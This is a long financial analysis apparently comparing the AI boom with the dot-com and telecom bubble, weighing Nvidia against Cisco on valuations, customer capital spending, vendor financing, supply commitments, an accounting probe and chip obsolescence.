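The best argument against a bubble comes from Ed Yardeni, an American market strategist, who says earnings are driving the rally. He calls it "FEMO", for fabulous earnings momentum, as opposed to the fear of missing out that drove the late 1990s. Nvidia's figures support him. Its forward P/E fell from 21 in June to 17 on 5 October while its share price climbed to a record, so profit forecasts must have risen faster than the price. Qualcomm's P/E, by contrast, more than doubled in the last weeks of 1999 without any new results.

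Other defenders rely on the comparison with Cisco. *Blase?* reports that the strategist Hou Wey Fook saw no bubble in Nvidia at 17 times earnings. The newsletter Opening Bell Daily points out that Cisco and Oracle once traded at more than 120 times forward earnings, and that the companies leading AI are among the most profitable in history. South thinks the earnings and valuation suggest a different conclusion from the share-price chart. Hou gave his view a day before the peak, but the fall that followed does not refute it, because a share can lose half its value without having been in a bubble.

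Burke also said memory profits could last longer than before because some kinds of memory now go into data centres that their owners regard as essential, while earlier booms depended on sales of computers and phones.

On the other side, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, compared the Nasdaq 100's high of 6 October to the dot-com peak of March 2000 and doubled his holding of options that pay out if the index falls. According to South, Burry also predicted that investors who believed in Nvidia would get one more good chance to sell. Soon afterwards the shares jumped 33% in a day. The comparison holds for the speed of the fall and the ten-year P/E, but not for the leading companies' ratios.

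Dario Perkins, an economist at the research company TS Lombard, wrote in June that Nvidia might be the new Cisco, as 金融界's *AI泡沫再成舆论焦点？* (2026) reported. He argued that the internet transformed the economy, but that Cisco's profit took far longer to arrive than its share price implied. His argument fits Palantir, and possibly Anthropic, better than Nvidia. To justify Cisco's price, reported profit per share had to grow by 41% a year for ten years. By the same calculation, Nvidia's record price required growth of about 15% a year.

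Essaye's argument is stronger because it does not depend on high ratios. He noticed in June that leading AI companies were growing very fast but trading at low multiples, and he took this to mean that investors doubted the growth would continue. If Google cancelled ten data centres because they cost too much or earned too little, he said, Nvidia, Micron, Broadcom and Sandisk would all face large cancellations at once. He did not predict when this might happen, and Nvidia's shares rose for more than three months after he wrote. But a fall in customers' spending turned Cisco's record sales into a loss, and a low P/E would not have prevented that.

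South suggests watching whether Nvidia meets its own forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027. A miss would make the Cisco comparison much more convincing. Meeting the forecast would be weaker evidence against the comparison, because in the last quarter before Cisco's sales collapsed, they were still up 55% from a year earlier.

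## Could AI spending fall the way telecom spending did?

AI spending could fall as sharply as telecom spending did, but such a fall would probably hurt Nvidia less than the telecom fall hurt Cisco. The biggest buyers of AI equipment are rich companies that pay mostly out of their own cash flow, whereas telecom start-ups relied on investors' money. However, almost half of Nvidia's data-centre sales go to other buyers, and many of those depend on investors, lenders or Nvidia itself.

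### Who pays for the data centres?

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related capital spending will be about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to Wang and Chen. Much of the money comes from a few technology companies that run enormous data centres. The table gives figures for three of them, from their 2025 annual results and the plans they announced alongside them.

| Company | Cash from operations, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Share of cash spent | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
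|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | 92% | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet | $164.7 billion | $91.4 billion | 55% | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | 62% | $115–135 billion |
| Total | $420 billion | $292 billion | 70% | $490–520 billion |

Their combined cash flow grew by 26% in 2025. If it grew as fast again in 2026, these plans would use between 92% and 98% of it. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But the companies would have almost no cash left for dividends and share buybacks, so they would have to borrow for those or cut them. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, spent only 47% of its cash flow in fiscal 2025.

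These companies would still earn money from advertising, shopping and office software if AI disappointed, so they are much safer borrowers than Winstar or Global Crossing were. They are not necessarily reliable customers, though, because Nvidia would lose their orders whether they went bankrupt or chose to stop building.

The newer data-centre operators look more like the telecom borrowers. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, mostly to AI developers and large technology companies. Oracle, an old and profitable software company, has borrowed heavily to enter the same business.

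| Company | Debt | Debt compared with a year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing, at its bankruptcy in January 2002 | $12.4 billion | about 3.3 times |
| CoreWeave, September 2025 | about $19 billion | about 4.4 times |
| Oracle, May 2025 | about $93 billion | 1.6 times |

In the quarter to September 2025, CoreWeave's operating profit of $52 million covered a sixth of its $311 million interest bill. In the year to May 2025, Oracle spent slightly more on equipment than its operations brought in as cash. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45–50 billion that year, about half of it by selling shares and similar securities.

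CoreWeave says it borrows against signed contracts, which Global Crossing mostly did not have. By September 2025, customers had promised it $55.6 billion of future business. But up to $22.4 billion of that came from OpenAI and depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. Investors seem worried about this, because CoreWeave's shares fell sharply on 4 December 2026, the day of the reports about OpenAI's flat revenue, according to Xinhua.

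### Nvidia's support for its customers

Cisco lent relatively little to its customers, while Lucent lent a lot. By a similar measure, Nvidia has promised more than either, although most of its promises have not yet taken effect. Nvidia sold $362 billion of products and services in the four quarters to October 2026.

| Form of support | Amount | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for one campus in Ohio | up to $105 billion | 29% |
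| Other guarantees | about $13 billion | 4% |
| Promises to rent capacity that smaller cloud companies cannot fill | $32 billion | 9% |
| Shares in other companies, July 2026 | $99 billion | 27% |
| Promised purchases of more shares, July 2026 | $25 billion | 7% |

The first three rows are October figures from South. They add up to 41% of a year's sales, compared with 24% for Lucent's promised credit in September 2000 and about 10% for Cisco's. The shares come from Nvidia's quarterly report for July, and some of those companies are not customers.

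The Ohio guarantee is for a data-centre campus that SB Energy, a developer backed by Japan's SoftBank, is building for OpenAI. Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to cover part of OpenAI's rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults. In return, the campus will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) puts OpenAI's total agreement there at roughly 8 gigawatts, of which the guarantee covers about 4.25. Nvidia may choose to back most of the rest later.

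No part of this guarantee is likely to be in force yet. It takes effect in nine stages, as each data centre opens and its lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first to open in its fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. The amount shrinks over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and chip orders are under way. The guarantees that can cost Nvidia money today are therefore the others, which total about $13 billion, up from $3.5 billion in July.

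The rental promises work differently. Suppose a pump-hire company wants to buy $10 million of pumps from Alder, but its bank doubts that drillers will hire them. Alder promises to hire any idle pumps itself for six years, up to a set amount. The bank lends, and Alder makes the sale and gets a share of the hire fees if business is good. But if drilling stops, Alder loses new orders and has to pay to hire the idle pumps. Nvidia has made this kind of deal with smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds.

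Kress rejects the charge that this is circular financing. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports her argument that independent lenders judge every deal on its merits and that Nvidia is "not making loans". That is true, but guaranteeing a customer's debts is also vendor financing, and a lender who relies on Nvidia's promise has less reason to worry about the borrower. Her better point is that Nvidia could afford the losses. The whole $105 billion is about five months of its recent profit, and Lucent's finances were much weaker. But OpenAI would be most likely to default when Nvidia's profit was already falling.

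Bond investors reacted to reports in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion in Ohio. The yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years roughly doubled, from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to Bill Birmingham of the investment company Rex Financial, whom Gerut quotes. That is still a low price.

Nvidia is also waiting longer to be paid. *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) shows that its average collection time rose from 45 days in April 2026 to 60 in July. Tunguz says it had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous eight quarters, but Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gives 53 days for October 2025 and 51 for January 2026, so the increase is less dramatic than he suggests. Nvidia now gives some customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders.

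Nvidia's shares in other companies could hurt it in a way that Cisco's did not. Cisco could record the falling value of its holdings on the balance sheet alone, but today's accounting rules require companies to include such changes in profit. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia recorded $12.5 billion of unrealised gains on listed shares it still held. Before tax, those gains equalled about a tenth of its net profit. A fall in AI shares would turn them into losses, even if Nvidia sold as many chips as before.

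In August, Nvidia announced another plan to raise outside money for AI infrastructure. It and several investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, want to raise more than $500 billion, subject to final agreements. Nvidia may choose to guarantee part of the equipment's value at the end of a project. That guarantee would cost Nvidia the most after a crash, when used chips would sell for the least.

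### Orders to suppliers

Cisco's worst loss in 2001 came from parts it had bought or promised to buy. The amount Nvidia has promised to buy from its suppliers has grown much faster than its sales.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Sales in the quarter | Commitments in quarters of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
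| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

The first two commitment figures come from Fortune (2026). The last appears in South's article and in Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At the October quarter's cost of sales, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production. If sales grow by 70% next year, as Nvidia forecast in August, it would pay for about two years.

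Part of the increase comes from higher memory chip prices and part from longer contracts. In July, only a third of the total was due before the end of January 2027, and almost as much was due in each of the next two years. Nvidia can cancel or change some of the agreements before it places firm orders. The contracts may also have locked in memory prices before they rose further, as fund manager John Belton of Gabelli Funds told Gerut.

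Cisco's $2.25 billion inventory charge was about two and a half times its reported profit in its best sales quarter. An equally large charge relative to profit at Nvidia would be about $168 billion, or 43% of its supply commitments, and would take a very deep slump. Nvidia has already taken a larger charge than Cisco's in dollars. In the first half of its fiscal 2026, it set aside $3.1 billion for supplies it no longer needed, mostly after American export rules blocked sales of a chip it had designed for China. That was about 3% of its sales for the half-year, while Cisco's charge was nearly half of a quarter's sales.

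Nvidia also depends on a few customers. Three direct customers provided 14%, 11% and 11% of its October-quarter revenue, and in July five customers owed 70% of the $63 billion it was waiting to collect. Direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for the cloud companies, so these figures do not show exactly whose spending matters. Sales by type of buyer are more useful, and they show that the largest cloud companies' share of data-centre sales fell from 59% to 55% in the year to July. Sales to other buyers, which have weaker finances, therefore grew faster.

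### The accounting probe and the late quarterly report

Nvidia published its October results on 17 November but missed the 4 December deadline for the full quarterly report. It had not missed a quarterly report deadline since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Three days before the deadline, Kress had told a conference that Nvidia was "well into completing" the report.

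Nvidia itself has confirmed a good deal:

- It has a "material weakness" in its financial controls, because senior managers set a poor example and failed to report relationships as company policy requires.
- Investors should no longer rely on its earlier assessments of those controls, or on the opinion of its auditor, PwC, about them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026).
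- Its board is investigating Jensen Huang's relationships, and those of a former executive, Ajay Puri, with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer.
- It is checking whether certain shipments of advanced chips in Taiwan complied with American rules, and whether it accounted for them properly, as ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reported.

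The evidence for the SEC's own investigation is weaker because Reuters relied on unnamed sources in its 20 November report. The AP article about the late report, published by ABC News, describes only Nvidia's internal investigations.

A material weakness means there is a reasonable chance that a serious error in the accounts would go unnoticed, but it does not mean that one exists. PwC's opinion on the controls is separate from its opinion on the accounts. None of these disclosures corrects a sales or profit figure. Nvidia said it would file within the five-day extension period.

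The Taiwan review could still matter, because customers based there bought $27 billion of Nvidia's products in the July quarter, 28% of its sales and three times as much as a year earlier. Most of that presumably went into servers for American cloud companies, and the review covers only some of the shipments. But the size and speed of Nvidia's profit growth are the main argument against comparing it with Cisco, so any doubt about the accounts weakens that argument more than the dollar value of those shipments suggests.

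### Do AI developers earn enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic differ from Winstar in their sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) passed $20 billion in 2025 and was about $50 billion in November 2026. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Few companies of that size have grown so fast.

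OpenAI's growth then stopped for two months, which left it about $12 billion short of its target for the quarter. Xinhua, citing media reports, linked the shortfall to a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Demand therefore seems to have been OpenAI's problem in the autumn, although Kress told investors in August that computing power, not customer demand, limits the AI developers' growth.

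Kress expected the developers to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in its next fiscal year, or roughly $174 billion of equipment on the August sales forecast of about $695 billion. The developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, so they do not pay for all of it at once. By Wang and Chen's method, that equipment needs about $70 billion of revenue a year, if it lasts five years and running costs and investors' returns each take 10% of its price a year.

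That is the bill for one year's purchases. Each further year of purchases adds another, so revenue has to rise by about $70 billion a year to keep up, even before the developers pay their staff. OpenAI added roughly $30 billion of annualised revenue in the first eleven months of 2026, and Anthropic added more than $20 billion in the first few months. If growth continued at those rates, it could come close to covering the bills. Two flat months at OpenAI do not show that growth will slow, but a year without growth would leave the developers dependent on new investors, as the telecom start-ups were in 2000.

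By the same method, the whole industry's $765 billion of capital spending requires about $306 billion of revenue a year, or $408 billion if the equipment lasts three years. Not all of that has to come from chatbots and coding tools. Meta and Alphabet also use AI to choose advertisements, and the benefit appears in their advertising revenue. The size of that benefit is hard to estimate because nobody outside the companies can see what their revenue would have been without AI.

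A shortfall at OpenAI could also mean that customers had moved to Anthropic or Google. Total demand for chips would then hold up, and Kress argues that other customers could use the same equipment. But if OpenAI could not pay CoreWeave and Oracle, strong demand at Anthropic would help them only if Anthropic rented the same data centres at a similar price.

### Scarce chips and unused fibre

Most of the fibre in the ground was unused in 2001, whereas AI computing power has been scarce. Nvidia described its cloud chips as "sold out" in its results for October 2025.

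Nvidia's managers said that customers were fully using the Hopper and Ampere chips they had bought in earlier years, according to a summary by VectorShift. In August 2026 Huang said that demand was growing by 100% a year but that supply would allow growth of only 70%. Nvidia has been raising its prices by about 15% to cover more expensive memory, according to Birmingham.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Cisco is a better comparison for a chipmaker than fibre is, and Cisco's products were also scarce only months before its sales collapsed. A shortage at the supplier is weak evidence that the final users will keep paying.

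Shortages elsewhere could also leave chips idle. Nvidia's July report lists the risk that customers will postpone purchases because they lack finished data centres or funding. Birmingham thought raising prices was dangerous while nobody knew what return Nvidia's customers were earning on AI.

### How long do AI chips last?

Fibre stays usable for decades, and its owners can make old strands carry far more data by fitting better lasers at the ends. An AI chip's capacity, by contrast, is fixed when it ships. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, and buyers switch quickly. Hopper, its main product in 2023 and 2024, brought in only about $2 billion in the October quarter of 2025. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale.

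Companies that own chips must estimate how long the chips will be useful, and their estimates differ. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. Michael Burry has argued that two to three years is more realistic. For $100 billion of servers, the yearly cost deducted from reported profit is $18 billion over five and a half years, compared with $40 billion over two and a half.

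Ampere chips date from 2020 and were still in full use in 2025, but this does not refute Burry, because chips stay in use longest during a shortage. An owner keeps a chip running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. Suppose an old chip uses $1,000 of power a year and rents for $4,000. If a crash cut rents by 80%, the chip would earn $800 and the owner would switch it off. A new chip that does five times the work for twice the power would still earn $4,000 against a $2,000 power bill.

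### What would an AI crash leave behind?

Buyers of bankrupt fibre networks paid a few cents on the dollar for assets that lasted for decades. Less of a bankrupt AI data centre would last, because around 60% to 70% of its cost is for equipment that may be obsolete within a few years. That share is based on Huang's statement in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products.

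The rest lasts longer: land, buildings, cooling and, above all, grid connections. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025, according to Wang and Chen. If that demand didn't appear, factories and households could use the new power plants and lines, provided they were in the right places. Cheap second-hand chips would also help universities and small companies for a few years, as cheap bandwidth helped online video. Trained AI models would survive too, since they are files that anyone with the rights can copy.

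Unused fibre held down prices for years because it never wore out. AI chips become obsolete quickly, so a glut of them would shrink and orders might recover sooner than carriers' orders did.

### How badly would a telecom-style fall hurt Nvidia?

After the boom, Cisco's sales to carriers fell by more than half and its sales to other customers fell by 12% to 19%. Suppose Nvidia's largest cloud customers cut their orders by 15% and its other data-centre customers cut theirs by half. If each group's share of sales were the same as in July, Nvidia's quarterly sales would fall 29%, from $115.8 billion to about $83 billion. Cisco's sales fell by almost the same amount, 30%, in the spring of 2001.

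The comparison with Cisco fails most clearly on profits. Cisco's adjusted profit fell by 83% in that quarter, while Nvidia's operating profit would fall by about a third, from $77.5 billion to $53 billion, because Nvidia keeps 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products and its running expenses are only $9.2 billion a quarter.

A fair criticism is that the calculation leaves out what did the most damage in 2001. If competition also cut Nvidia's gross margin to the 62% that Cisco had before its collapse, operating profit would fall by 46%. Write-offs of unwanted supplies, losses on Nvidia's shares in AI companies and payments under its guarantees would reduce profit further.

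The size of those extra losses depends on when the fall comes. In 2027 the Ohio guarantee would probably not yet be in force, and OpenAI could still abandon the later stages. By 2030 several of the data centres should be open, and Nvidia would owe part of the rent on each if OpenAI could not pay.
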